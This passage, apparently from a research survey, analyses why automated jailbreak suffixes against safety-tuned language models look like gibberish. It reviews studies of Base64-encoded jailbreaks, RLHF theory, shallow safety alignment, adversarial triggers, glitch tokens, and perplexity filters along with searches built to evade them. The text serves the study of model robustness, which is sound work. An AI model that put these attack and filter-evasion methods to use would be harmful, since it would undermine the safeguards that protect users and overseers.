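| Request and reply both in Base64 | 34% | 38% |
| Instruction to open with an agreement | 22% | 0% |
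| Instruction to open with "Hello!" | 6% | 0% |

Encoding only the request worked for just three of the 32 requests (9%), and GPT-4 still refused 88% of them. The large effect appeared only when the reply was in Base64 as well. Wei and colleagues suggest that a model's refusal depends partly on the text it has already written, and that harmful text is harder to recognise in Base64. The results for the opening words support the other idea, at least for GPT-4, because a neutral greeting had much less effect than an agreement.

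GPT-3.5 Turbo gave an unclear response to 91% of the fully encoded requests, apparently because it couldn't read them. Mismatched generalisation requires a model that can understand the prompt, so a more capable model can have more weaknesses of this kind. Wei and colleagues therefore argue that scale alone won't solve the problem.

Adversarial suffixes only partly fit mismatched generalisation. A Base64 prompt hides the request in an unusual format, whereas GCG leaves the request in English and adds unusual text after it. The suffix containing "putting Sure" looks more like a case of competing objectives that the search happened to find. Both mechanisms could operate in a single suffix. The strongest attacks that Wei and colleagues wrote by hand combined them, with success rates of 94% on GPT-4 and 81% on Claude.

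Their evidence is indirect, as they acknowledge, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called the two failure modes a prominent hypothesis and the causes insufficiently understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) argues more confidently that safety training only redistributes probability among things the model could already do, and is therefore unlikely to generalise to attacks outside the training distribution. The premise matches the formula for π*, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because the formula allows a network to shift probability toward refusal on every kind of prompt or only on familiar ones.

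*Mission Impossible* (2024) proposes changing the reference instead of the margin, by measuring the KL penalty from the reference model's response to a safe version of the harmful prompt. In the toy example, if the reference model complied with the safe version only 10% of the time, a margin of 1 would be enough to bring compliance with the harmful prompt down to 4%. The change still applies only to prompts in the training set, and *Mission Impossible* stresses that the size of the preference dataset is crucial.

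### Behaviour that tuning leaves possible

Because exp(R/β) is greater than zero for any finite reward, π* gives a response zero probability only if the reference model does. RLHF can make a harmful answer very rare, but it can't rule one out. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under certain assumptions, some prompt will bring such behaviour back.

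They treat the model as a mixture of two writers. With probability α the text comes from a badly behaved component, P₋, and otherwise it comes from a well-behaved one, P₊. After a prompt s, Bayes' rule updates the odds:

odds of the bad component = α/(1 − α) × P₋(s)/P₊(s)

A prompt that the bad component is much more likely to write than the good one therefore shifts the model toward bad behaviour. Let d be a lower bound on the average amount by which each further sentence from the bad component raises the log of that ratio. (Wolf and colleagues call it β, but it has nothing to do with the β of RLHF.) Then there is a prompt of

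(1/d) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

sentences that brings the model's average behaviour score below γ + ε. Scores run from −1 (very bad) to 1 (very good), and Wolf and colleagues assume that the bad component's average score never rises above γ, a negative number. If α is one in a million, d is 5 and ε is 0.01, four sentences are enough. If α is one in a billion, it takes six. Making the bad behaviour a thousand times rarer costs the attacker two sentences.

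The result depends heavily on two assumptions. The bad component has to behave badly after every possible prompt, and it has to remain distinguishable from the good one however long the text becomes. A non-zero probability of bad behaviour doesn't guarantee either. For example, if a model complies with 4% of harmful requests at random, whatever the prompt, then no prompt can raise its probability of complying.

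Nobody can extract the components from a real model, so as a substitute Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B chat to behave badly. They sampled sentences from the copy and used them as prompts for the original. The original's behaviour changed after about three sentences, which fits the theory. But the experiments concerned disagreeable and anti-immigration statements rather than refusals. Wolf and colleagues also found that d was about five times larger for the RLHF model than for the pretrained one, and conjecture that RLHF makes bad behaviour rarer but easier to single out.

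Zou and colleagues call their suffixes consistent with this result, and they are, but the theorem gives no reason to expect gibberish in particular. The prompts in the proof are readable sentences that a badly behaved writer would produce. A meaningless string would also work if P₋(s)/P₊(s) were large enough, since only the ratio matters and both probabilities can be tiny. The theorem therefore supports the expectation that both readable and unreadable working prompts exist, but it doesn't imply that refusal is weaker on either kind.

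### Why the opening words change most

GCG's target text is the beginning of an answer, which is also where safety tuning changes a model most. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) drew attention to this pattern, now called shallow safety alignment, by comparing base and tuned versions of Llama-2 and Gemma. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current models as differing from their base models almost exclusively in the first few output tokens.

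The formula for π* explains part of this. Suppose every response beginning with "I cannot" is a refusal, every response beginning with "Sure" complies, and the reward depends only on whether the model refuses or complies. Then exp(R/β) is the same for all responses with the same opening, so it cancels out of the probability of the remaining words given that opening. After the opening, π* is identical to the reference model.

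Real models sometimes begin with "Sure" and then refuse. If the reference model refuses 1% of the time after that opening, a margin of 4 raises the figure to 36%, so the ideal model would often refuse even after starting with "Sure". But RLHF trains the model on its own responses. Once it has learned to open with a refusal, it rarely writes "Sure" after a harmful request, so it gets little training in refusing after that opening.

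Other explanations concern the data and the training process. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) lists three: people usually put a refusal at the start of a reply, the KL penalty discourages unnecessary changes, and the first tokens strongly influence everything after them. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) argues that supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and DPO all produce larger gradients at early positions, and therefore change the model's behavior more there.

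Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, turn this into a theorem. Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the score of a correct token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives it. For example, if a base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.05, then 1 − p is 0.95, but for a later word with a probability of 0.99 it is only 0.01. Assuming that a base model becomes almost certain of each next token once a refusal or a harmful answer has begun, Lyu and colleagues show that gradients at those later positions are small at the start of training, for both supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

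To check the assumption, Lyu and colleagues measured the probabilities that Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B gave to the tokens of refusals and harmful answers to 256 instructions. The averages rose sharply after the opening. They argue that values around 0.5 are already high for open-ended text, but 0.5 is far from certainty, and at that value the adjustment still has half its maximum strength. Unless many individual tokens are close to certain, the effect in real models should be much milder than in the theorem. Shallow tuning also isn't inevitable. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a staged version of DPO suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO at positions 20 to 100.

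Shallow tuning helps explain why a suffix can achieve so much by changing only the start of a response. It doesn't favour gibberish over readable text, because a readable suffix that made "Sure" equally likely would exploit the same weakness. Shallow tuning leaves a gap in training on unusual responses, whereas the safety-tuning explanation of gibberish depends on a gap in training on unusual prompts.

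### Three rival claims

The theory leaves room for three claims about safety-tuned models:

- Refusal is absent on unnatural input. The effective margin there is zero, and the tuned model behaves like its reference model.
- Refusal is weaker on unnatural input, with a margin that is smaller than on prose but still above zero.
- Refusal is no weaker on unnatural input, and the gibberish comes from the search.

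They make different predictions, provided that researchers compare prompts with the same request and take account of how each prompt affects the reference model.

| Experiment | If refusal is absent | If refusal is weaker | If refusal is no weaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add random gibberish to a harmful request | The model complies as often as its reference model | The model complies more often than the reference model's behaviour would predict | Any change matches the change in the reference model |
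| Make the input steadily less natural | The margin falls to zero | The margin shrinks | The margin stays about the same |
| Compare readable and unreadable suffixes that affect the reference model equally | Unreadable ones work far more often | Unreadable ones work more often | Both work equally often |
| Train the model to refuse on unnatural input | Large gains against gibberish | Moderate gains against gibberish | No more gain than from extra training on readable attacks |

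If searches on models without safety tuning, or searches for harmless targets, usually returned readable text, that would count against the third claim. Unreadable results would be compatible with all three claims.

The claim that refusal is absent on unnatural input looks too strong as a general rule. Base64 is highly unnatural input, yet when requests were written in it and the reply was to be in plain text, GPT-4 refused most of them and Claude v1.3 refused nearly all. The weaker search methods that Zou and colleagues tried on Llama-2-7B-Chat also count against the claim. The suffixes they produced were presumably just as unreadable, but worked on at most 1% of unseen requests. A model that had no refusal on gibberish should have answered far more.

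Choosing between the other two claims is harder. The higher success rate when both the prompt and the reply were in Base64 seems to favour weaker refusal, but asking for an encoded reply may also have changed how the reference model would respond, and outsiders had no access to that model. A compliance rate alone can't separate the two effects, as the 46% and 47% in the toy example show. Researchers also need to know what the model would have done with the same prompt before its safety tuning.

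## Experiments with untuned models and harmless targets

If the gibberish comes mainly from the search method, searches should return it even when there is no refusal to overcome. Researchers have run such searches since 2019, mostly for reasons unrelated to jailbreaks. Some worked on models with no safety tuning, and others made chat models write harmless sentences.

### Early triggers

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019), Wallace, Feng and colleagues searched for short strings that push a model toward a chosen output whatever text accompanies them. Their search starts from a repeated word such as "the" and uses the gradient to pick replacements, much as GCG does. One model they attacked was GPT-2, which OpenAI had pretrained on web text but not tuned to refuse anything. For the smallest GPT-2, the search returned six tokens that Wallace and colleagues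 call nonsensical. With this string as the prompt, 63 of 100 outputs contained an explicitly racist statement. The string includes the name of a group of people, but that name alone led to such statements in only 2 of 100 outputs. The same string worked almost as well on a GPT-2 model three times the size.

GPT-2 had no safety tuning, so a gap in safety tuning can't explain why this string looks like nonsense. But this is only one string, and results on other tasks are more mixed.

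Wallace and colleagues found that adding "zoning tapping fiennes" to the front of positive film reviews cut a classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. But they had banned opinion words from their search, which might otherwise have returned something as obvious as "amazing" for negative reviews. The phrase is therefore strange partly because the ban removed the readable solutions.

Another task was to decide whether one sentence follows from a second, contradicts it, or does neither. Adding the single word "nobody" made one model label 99.43% of the sentences that did follow as contradictions. "Nobody" was also the word most strongly associated with contradictions in the training data. Other strongly associated words, such as "no", worked nearly as well without any search. The result shows that a readable string can be among the best solutions if the training data associates it with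 the target label, although a search for one word from a list of whole words can hardly return gibberish.

The strings found for models that answer questions about a paragraph were partly readable. Those for "why" questions contained "because" among punctuation and other question words. Deleting tokens always made a string less effective on the model used to find it, but sometimes made it more effective on another. When Wallace and colleagues trimmed one "why" string, its success rate on a second model rose from 49.7% to 72.9%. Some of the nonsense had evidently been fitted to quirks of the model used to find the string.

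Wallace and colleagues suggested that future research look for grammatical triggers, and others soon did. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) reports strings that fool classifiers and look natural to people. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) pursues the same goal for sentiment analysis, on the grounds that simple rules can detect ungrammatical strings. Readable triggers therefore existed for these classifiers, but researchers had to change the search to find them.

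### Useful nonsense

In *AutoPrompt*, Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) used a similar search to find out what BERT and RoBERTa, two pretrained models that fill in blanks in a text, had learned from pretraining alone. For sentiment analysis, they gave the model a sentence from a film review, a few optimised tokens and a blank. The word the model put in the blank showed whether it classified the sentence as positive or negative.

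The best string for RoBERTa, "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally", gave 91.4% accuracy, compared with 85.2% for "this movie was", a prompt that Shin and colleagues wrote themselves. The difference was larger for BERT, with 82.3% for the automated prompt and 63.2% for the handwritten one. The comparison somewhat favors the automated prompts, because the automated method also chose which words in the blank would count as positive or negative.

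Shin and colleagues then tested BERT's recall of facts, such as which position an athlete plays. Optimised prompts led BERT to the right answer 43.3% of the time, compared with 31.1% for hand-written prompts and 34.1% for the best earlier method that used one prompt per type of fact. The optimised prompt for athletes' positions was "ediatric striker ice baseman defensive", which is ungrammatical but contains several sports terms. The researchers had barred proper nouns and common answers from the optimised prompts. Hand-written prompts did comparatively well when the relation was easy to phrase, as with "was born in".

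The search had up to 1,000 example facts for each relation, which helps explain why it beat prompts written by hand. Neither BERT nor RoBERTa would have refused these tasks. The nonsense was simply effective at eliciting the answers, and its topical words suggest that the models were responding to some of its content.

### Eight hundred target sentences

In *Talking Nonsense*, a 2024 workshop paper, Valeriia Cherepanova and James Zou (not the Zou who led the GCG paper) used GCG to make chat models write particular sentences. They took 200 targets from each of four sources: opening sentences of Wikipedia articles, news headlines, first sentences of corporate emails, and harmful strings from AdvBench, a collection from the GCG paper that includes threats and abuse. The models were Llama-2-Chat and Vicuna, each in versions with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters.

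Unlike a suffix attack, this set-up includes no request in plain English, so the entire prompt consists of twenty optimised tokens. Cherepanova and Zou counted a prompt as successful only if the model's output contained the exact target text. They had the model choose its most probable token at every step, so random sampling did not affect the result.

| Model | Wikipedia | News headlines | Emails | Harmful strings |
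|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 66% | 40% | 35% | 81% |
| Vicuna-13B | 71% | 44% | 35% | 77% |
| Llama-2-7B | 40% | 29% | 20% | 55% |
| Llama-2-13B | 30% | 13% | 13% | 42% |

Llama 2 was harder to steer than Vicuna, which Cherepanova and Zou tentatively attribute to Vicuna's extensive tuning for helpfulness. The search method also mattered. They report in an appendix that the success rate for Wikipedia sentences on Llama-2-7B was 40% with GCG and 15% with AutoPrompt.

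Short targets were much easier to elicit. For targets of up to ten tokens, the success rate was 91% on Vicuna-7B and 71% on Llama-2-7B, but for targets longer than 22 tokens it fell below 20% on Vicuna-7B and below 10% on Llama-2-7B. Cherepanova and Zou suggest that a prompt mainly influences the first few tokens of the output, and that later tokens depend increasingly on the text already generated. Longer prompts also helped, and going from 20 to 30 tokens raised the success rate for Wikipedia sentences on Llama-2-7B from 40% to 67%.

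The targets' own perplexity probably mattered too. Wikipedia and AdvBench, the sources with the most predictable sentences, had the highest success rates, and the rate for random strings of tokens was below 3%. However, there was no clear trend among individual sentences, and four sources are too few to establish a link between perplexity and success.

### How random the prompts were

The prompts looked as strange as adversarial suffixes do. On Llama-2-7B their log perplexity averaged 11.73, compared with 11.56 for random tokens and 4.10 for natural prompts. A model that assigned equal probability to all 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary would score 10.4, so Llama 2 predicted these prompts worse than uniform guessing would have.

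The optimised prompts weren't random, though. Cherepanova and Zou also calculated conditional entropy, which measures how hard it is to guess a token from the one before it. It was 13.35 for random strings, 13.08 for the optimised prompts and 12.06 for natural prompts, so by this measure the optimised prompts were about a fifth of the way from random strings to natural language.

The choice of tokens showed more structure than their order. On average, about two of the twenty tokens in a prompt came from the target sentence, although prompts with more of these tokens were not significantly more successful. Prompts for Wikipedia sentences often contained "wiki" or "Wikipedia", even though these words never appeared in the targets, and prompts for headlines sometimes contained "news" or "title". This is probably because such labels accompany this kind of text on the web, so a model trained to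 predict web pages assigns a higher probability to an encyclopaedic sentence after "wiki". This effect doesn't involve refusal. In the toy example from the previous section, the prompt changes what the reference model would write without changing the effective margin.

The prompts were also fragile. Removing or replacing one token made most of the successful prompts fail. Cherepanova and Zou say in their introduction that fewer than 20% survived this change, but in their results they say fewer than 30%. Changing two or more tokens broke over 90%, and removing all the punctuation broke 97%.

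This is consistent with the results of Rakotonirina and colleagues, who could shorten most of their ten-token prompts. They looked for tokens that a prompt could do without, whereas Cherepanova and Zou removed tokens at random. If about two or three tokens out of ten are dispensable, removing one at random will usually remove one that the prompt needs. The two studies used different models, so the agreement is only rough.

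### Are harmful sentences easier to produce?

Every model in the table wrote harmful strings more often than harmless sentences. Cherepanova and Zou conclude that such models may not be effectively aligned for out-of-distribution prompts. They reason that safety tuning should make abusive text harder to elicit, so if it is no harder to elicit with gibberish prompts, the tuning must not be working on those prompts.

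The success rates don't isolate the effect of safety tuning, because target length and perplexity also affect them, and Cherepanova and Zou don't adjust for either when they compare targets from different sources. On Llama-2-7B, the rate for harmful strings was 15 percentage points above that for Wikipedia sentences, which was in turn 20 points above that for emails. Safety tuning doesn't explain why Wikipedia sentences would be easier to elicit than emails, so other properties of the targets can produce differences of this size.

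The harmful strings' lead over Wikipedia sentences also shrinks when outputs very similar to the target count as successes, not just exact matches. In an appendix, Cherepanova and Zou report that it falls from 15 points to 9 on Llama-2-7B and from 15 to 3 on Vicuna-7B. On Vicuna-13B, the harmful strings do worse, with a success rate of 80% compared with 84% for the Wikipedia sentences. Part of the original lead seems to come from the harmful strings being easier to reproduce exactly.

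The results lack a comparison with the same models before safety tuning, which was possible because Meta released the base models. Suppose the base version of Llama-2-7B wrote 85% of the harmful strings and 40% of the Wikipedia sentences. The chat model's 55% and 40% would then mean that safety tuning had made harmful text considerably harder to elicit, even with gibberish prompts. If the base version also scored 55% and 40%, tuning would have had no visible effect. (The figures for the base version are invented.)

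Cherepanova and Zou also compared each target's probability after a gibberish prompt with its probability after a plain prompt, "Repeat this sentence:" followed by the target. The table gives the target's average log perplexity, where lower values mean the model assigned the target a higher probability.

| Model | Harmful, plain prompt | Harmful, gibberish | Wikipedia, plain prompt | Wikipedia, gibberish |
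|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.5 | 0.48 | 1.9 | 0.60 |
| Llama-2-13B | 2.19 | 0.45 | 1.57 | 0.53 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

At first sight, the results for Llama 2 support the safety-tuning explanation better than the success rates do. After a plain prompt, Llama-2-7B gave the tokens of harmful strings a typical probability of 8%, compared with 15% for Wikipedia sentences, as one would expect if it tended to avoid repeating abuse. After a gibberish prompt, the figures were 62% and 55%, and that tendency seemed to have disappeared.

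But the figures for gibberish come only from successful prompts. The model always chose its most probable token, so a prompt succeeded only if every token in the target was the most probable one at its step. The target's log perplexity after a successful prompt must therefore be fairly low, whether the target is harmful or not. If safety tuning still made harmful text less likely after gibberish, the effect would appear mainly as failed searches, which these averages leave out. On Llama-2-7B, searches failed for 45% of the harmful targets and 60% of the Wikipedia ones. A fair comparison would include these failures or use only targets of similar length and perplexity.

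With the plain prompt, Llama-2-7B had a loss of 2.3 on harmless emails, close to its 2.5 on harmful strings, so most of its apparent reluctance can't have been about harm. Llama 2 probably tends to begin with something like "Sure! Here is the sentence" before repeating a sentence, which would make an immediate repetition improbable whatever the sentence was. The gibberish prompts also came from a long GCG search to lower this loss, while nobody had optimised the plain prompt. For Vicuna, the plain prompt did better than the gibberish on every harmless source.

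Even a clear result would only partly apply to adversarial suffixes. Safety tuning mainly teaches a model to refuse requests, and the prompts in these experiments contain none. A model might write an abusive sentence after a meaningless prompt and still refuse a harmful request that ends in gibberish.

Another experiment in the paper suggests that fine-tuning does have some effect on how models respond to gibberish prompts. Cherepanova and Zou tested a version of Llama-2-7B that other researchers had fine-tuned to forget the Harry Potter books. GCG made the original model write 66% of 60 sentences about the books, but made the altered model write only 36%. The fine-tuning probably used ordinary prose, in which case its effects extended well beyond that kind of text. However, forgetting differs from refusal because fine-tuning that makes certain sentences improbable in general could work after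 any prompt, whereas a refusal depends on the model recognising what the user wants.

### Prompts with evil twins

Chat models also complicate the test because they typically reply to random tokens by saying that the question makes no sense, as Cherepanova and Zou observe. Even a harmless target therefore has to displace a reply that the model learned in tuning. Searches on models that have only been pretrained avoid this problem.

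*Prompts have evil twins*, by Melamed, McCabe and colleagues, tests whether a prompt that people can't understand can work like one they can. In their main experiment, they took 100 ordinary instructions, such as "Name two ways to aerate soil", and had Vicuna-7B write 100 responses to each. For each instruction, they then used GCG to find another prompt that made those responses as probable as possible. The result is an "evil twin", a garbled prompt with nearly the same effect as the original. The twin of the soil instruction still contains "aerate soil" and "ways", among fragments of other words.

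For comparison, they showed GPT-4 the responses and asked it to guess the prompt. Its guesses were readable questions, such as "How can I aerate soil in my garden?" When GCG started from arbitrary tokens, its prompts matched the originals about as well as GPT-4's guesses. When it started from GPT-4's guess, the result was better than the guess in 92% of cases but was garbled, as expected of a search that ignores readability.

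Melamed and colleagues also ran two variants of the search that made strange text less likely. The first added a term that rewards fluency. The resulting prompts were more fluent, and in 70% of cases they matched the originals less well than the unconstrained prompts did, but they still beat GPT-4's guesses in 81%. The second removed about 15,000 of the 32,000 tokens from the vocabulary, leaving only those that appeared in a collection of English text. These prompts had fewer special characters and worked about as well, so many of the foreign scripts and stray symbols in optimised prompts were unnecessary here.

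The untuned models in these searches were seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Melamed and colleagues say that GCG typically returns unintelligible prompts, and the ten-token prompts that Rakotonirina and colleagues found on the largest of these models were also partly fillers. These results and the string for GPT-2 support the explanation that the gibberish comes from the search, but they don't show whether refusal is equally strong on all kinds of text.

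There seems to be no general rule about whether automatically generated prompts are more sensitive to token order than natural ones. On Pythia, shuffling the tokens changed the effect of the twin less than that of the original sentence in nearly all of the 100 pairs at each model size, which suggests that the twins worked more like a collection of hints than like a sentence. On Vicuna there was no clear difference, and on Mistral-7B the twins were usually more sensitive to order. An earlier study cited by Rakotonirina and colleagues also found that automatically generated prompts were more sensitive to order than natural ones.

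### Whether the strings carry meaning

The twins also worked on other models. Melamed and colleagues gave 100 twins found on Vicuna to a range of chat models and asked GPT-4 to judge whether each response answered the original instruction. Gemini Pro got the top rating for 75 of them, GPT-4 for 62 and Claude 3 Haiku for 36, compared with 71 for Vicuna-7B itself. A string that worked only through an oddity of one model would be unlikely to get the right answer from others with different vocabularies and training. Since many twins retain words from the original instruction, the simplest explanation is that other models respond to those words.

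Duan, Zhao and colleagues, including Kolter, tested this idea further in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025). They searched for garbled versions of texts from which the models Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B could reconstruct the originals. They then gave the garbled texts to other models and asked questions about them in plain English. One set of texts described things that don't exist, so models couldn't answer from memory. The other consisted of 100 simple math word problems.

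Five models that had played no part in the search answered 80% of the questions about the invented things correctly when given the strings, compared with 98% when given the original text. On the word problems, they scored 54% with the strings and 88% with the original text. The nonsensical-looking strings therefore contained a good deal of usable information.

Much of this success was possible before the search began, however, because the search starts from the text's own words in shuffled order, with a few special characters added, whereas GCG usually starts from exclamation marks. The shuffled versions alone were enough for the five models to answer 54% of the questions about invented things and 27% of the word problems. The search added a substantial gain of about 26 percentage points in each case, but it produced more informative scrambled English rather than an alien language. For instance,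 a garbled problem about starfish still contains the words "starfish", "collected" and "arms" and all the numbers.

The ability to read these strings doesn't come from tuning. Duan and colleagues gave the word problems to the pretrained versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, with eight worked examples in normal English to show the format. Mistral solved 38% of the garbled problems and 71% of the normal ones, while Llama solved 42% and 87%. Duan and colleagues give no scores for text that was only shuffled in this experiment, so we can't tell how much the search contributed.

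Duan and colleagues also fine-tuned models on 1,000 pairs of instructions and answers, with the instructions garbled and the answers left in plain English. In a standard comparison of chat models, these models did about as well as models trained on the normal instructions, winning 49.71% of the time on average. They take this as evidence that models can learn to follow instructions from unnatural text. But models may learn much of this from the answers alone. On one commonsense test, Llama-3-8B scored 60% after training with the instructions left blank, 58% with garbled ones and 53% with normal ones. For two stronger models, blank instructions were clearly worse than garbled ones, so the garbled text probably helped them.

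Duan and colleagues conclude that models filter out the noise and infer the meaning from the remaining words. Rakotonirina and colleagues, whose title is a reply to the paper on evil twins, had already reached a similar conclusion about their prompts for Pythia. The two papers differ mainly in emphasis. Duan and colleagues stress that models can use text that people can't read, while Rakotonirina and colleagues stress that people can read more of it than they first think.

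The models partly understood scrambled text, which is one condition for mismatched generalisation. But the questions were harmless, so the experiments don't show whether refusal extends to such text.

### Glitch tokens

Some tokens make language models behave strangely on their own, so GCG might succeed by finding them. Rumbelow and Watkins described the best-known examples, now called glitch tokens, in a post on the Alignment Forum in early 2023. They had been developing a method for finding prompts that lead GPT-2 to a chosen output. While grouping tokens by their embeddings, they kept finding odd ones such as " SolidGoldMagikarp" and "cloneembedreportprint". Many of these tokens had embeddings unusually close to the average of all the embeddings.

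When asked to repeat one of these tokens, GPT-3 models often evaded the request, produced a different word or insulted the user. ChatGPT repeated " SolidGoldMagikarp" as "distribute", until OpenAI apparently fixed the problem that February. Rumbelow and Watkins tested all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary and found 374 that caused trouble. They called about 133 of these truly weird. The rest were mostly pieces of familiar words, such as "bsite", which ChatGPT repeated as "website".

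The usual explanation is that glitch tokens were common in the text used to build the vocabulary but rare in the text used to train the model. The model therefore has little chance to learn what they mean, and their embeddings stay near their starting values. They would be an extreme case of text that training never covered, and safety tuning would be even less likely than pretraining to cover them.

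Glitch tokens can't explain most optimised prompts, however. The 133 truly weird tokens made up about 0.3% of the vocabulary, so around one in twenty random strings of twenty tokens would contain any. A search could favour them, but the examples in *Talking Nonsense* consist mostly of ordinary word fragments, foreign words, punctuation and bits of code. Removing nearly half the vocabulary didn't make evil twins less effective, even though the tokens a model had rarely seen would presumably have been among the first removed. Glitch tokens also depend on a particular vocabulary and training set, so they are a poor explanation for strings that transfer from Vicuna to Gemini or GPT-4.

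A milder version of the idea is more plausible. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* found that the nouns in optimised prompts are relatively rare in the training data, so a model may have learned enough about such tokens to respond to them, but less than it has about common words. That could make its responses easier to manipulate. But unfamiliar input doesn't necessarily make a model more compliant. GPT-3 often responded to the glitch tokens by saying that it couldn't hear, didn't understand or couldn't do what the user had asked.

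## Experiments that change how natural the input is

To test whether refusal gets weaker as text gets stranger, researchers take harmful requests that models normally refuse and vary how natural the input is. Some have made attackers' suffixes more natural to see whether they still work, while others have made plain requests slightly less natural to see whether models still refuse.

"Natural" can mean readable to people, probable under the model, or similar to the examples that developers used in safety tuning. A typical GCG suffix is unreadable and improbable, and the safety data almost certainly contains nothing like it. Inputs that are unnatural in only one or two of these senses are better evidence of which sense matters.

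### What a perplexity filter catches

Because GCG suffixes have high perplexity, a developer can try to filter them out before the model answers. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested two perplexity filters in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*. One measured the perplexity of the whole prompt, and the other measured it in chunks of ten tokens and blocked the prompt if any chunk exceeded the limit. The researchers set the limits at the highest values found among the plain harmful requests in AdvBench, so those requests always passed when they had no suffix.

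Without a filter, the suffixes succeeded on 79% of requests to Vicuna-7B and 96% of requests to Guanaco-7B, the two models used in the search. The whole-prompt filter caught every attacked prompt on four of the five models tested and 99% on the fifth. But it blocked an average of 6% of ordinary instructions, and the chunked filter blocked 9%. When Guanaco calculated the perplexity, the chunked filter blocked 16%. Jain and colleagues consider it unacceptable for a filter to reject about one in ten harmless prompts outright.

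An attacker who knows about the filter can search for a less surprising suffix. To simulate this, Jain and colleagues added a perplexity term to GCG's loss:

L = (1 − w) × L_target + w × L_perplexity

When w is zero, the attack is ordinary GCG, and a larger w makes fluency count for more. The success rate dropped quickly as w increased, and eventually fell below the rate for requests with no suffix. At the largest w where the attack still had some effect, nearly all the prompts passed the whole-prompt filter, but only about a fifth passed the chunked one.

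At that weight, cutting the suffix from 20 tokens to 10 raised the attack's success rate from 32% to 52% and the share of prompts passing the chunked filter from 17% to 32%. Jain and colleagues report these rates separately, so we don't know how many prompts both passed the filter and worked.

A fluency requirement would hinder the attacker even if refusal were equally strong on all text, because the best fluent string can't be better than the best string overall. The attack's failure under the filter therefore doesn't show that refusal is stronger on natural text. GCG's single-token changes are also badly suited to producing fluent text. Jain and colleagues blame the weakness of current text optimisers and leave open whether better ones would defeat the filter.

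Having ChatGPT paraphrase each prompt before the target model received it cut the attack's success on Vicuna from 79% to 5%, the same as without a suffix. This is a poor test of naturalness, though, because ChatGPT usually left the suffix out, so Vicuna was refusing a plain request.

### Stronger searches under a limit

A year later, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues argued in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) that the earlier result had created a false sense of security. They measured perplexity with a bigram model, which estimates the probability of each token from the one before it, using counts from a trillion tokens of text. They required every stretch of eight tokens to stay within a perplexity limit that 99.9% of natural text would meet. Ordinary GCG suffixes almost never met it. When they restricted GCG to replacements that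 stayed within the limit, its average success rate across ten models was 24%, compared with 28% without the limit.

The filter has only a small effect, partly because its limit is so generous. A perplexity limit of 38,276 allows text that the bigram model predicts slightly worse than uniform guessing would. GCG evidently works without the strangest strings, but suffixes that pass this filter can still be gibberish.

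Stricter limits reduce attack success much more. Boreiko and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B with PRS, an attack that combines a random token search with a handwritten template around the request. On the same 50 requests, PRS succeeded 90% of the time without a filter and 62% of the time with the limit that 99.9% of natural text would pass. When they tightened the limit so that only 95% of natural text would pass, the success rate could hardly exceed 25%. A real service would be unlikely to accept that limit, because it would block one in twenty ordinary texts.

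PRS also reached 62% against a filter that computed Llama 2's perplexity on chunks of the input, like the one Jain and colleagues had tested, but it needed about seven times as much computation as without a filter. Boreiko and colleagues conclude that such filters work largely by increasing the computation that attacks need. On this view, the earlier attacks failed because their searches were too weak or too short, even though suitable strings existed.

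Their bigram counts also suggest that a suffix's appearance may not depend only on the search. Against Llama-2-7B, PRS without a limit often used pairs of tokens that were rare or absent in the collection. Against Llama-3.1-8B, the same search used more common pairs, and adding the limit lowered its success rate only from 97% to 96%. Boreiko and colleagues suggest that Meta may have trained the newer model to resist gibberish, which would push the search toward more ordinary text. Meta hasn't confirmed this, and the two models differ in many other ways. If this explanation is right, safety tuning can affect what suffixes look like, at least once a model has learned to resist the strangest ones.

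### Readable attacks

Researchers have since found readable suffixes that make safety-tuned models comply with harmful requests. Refusal can therefore fail without unnatural text, although such text may still make failure more likely.

Readable attacks work better than gibberish on some models and worse on others. Boreiko and colleagues compared GCG with AutoDAN, which evolves fluent text to accompany the request. In this comparison, neither attack had to stay within a perplexity limit.

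| Model | GCG | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 32% | 61% |
| Starling-7B | 61% | 69% |
| Vicuna-13B | 70% | 67% |
| Llama-2-13B | 28% | 0% |
| Llama-2-7B | 36% | 1% |

The results for Llama 2 are what we would expect if its refusals were weaker on unnatural text, but the results for Gemma 2 suggest the opposite. The attacks also differ in length, search method and strategy, so we can't tell from the table how much readability matters by itself. Developers may also have trained some of these models on prompts like AutoDAN's. In that case, the low success rates on Llama 2 would be due to training on that particular kind of attack, and other readable prompts might succeed more often.

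Handwritten jailbreaks don't need a search. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, 346 readable attempts succeeded against six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters, so readable jailbreaks work on more than the small models of 2023. The attempts came from a set of 100 prompts collected from more than 40 public sources, and nobody had adapted them to evade a filter.

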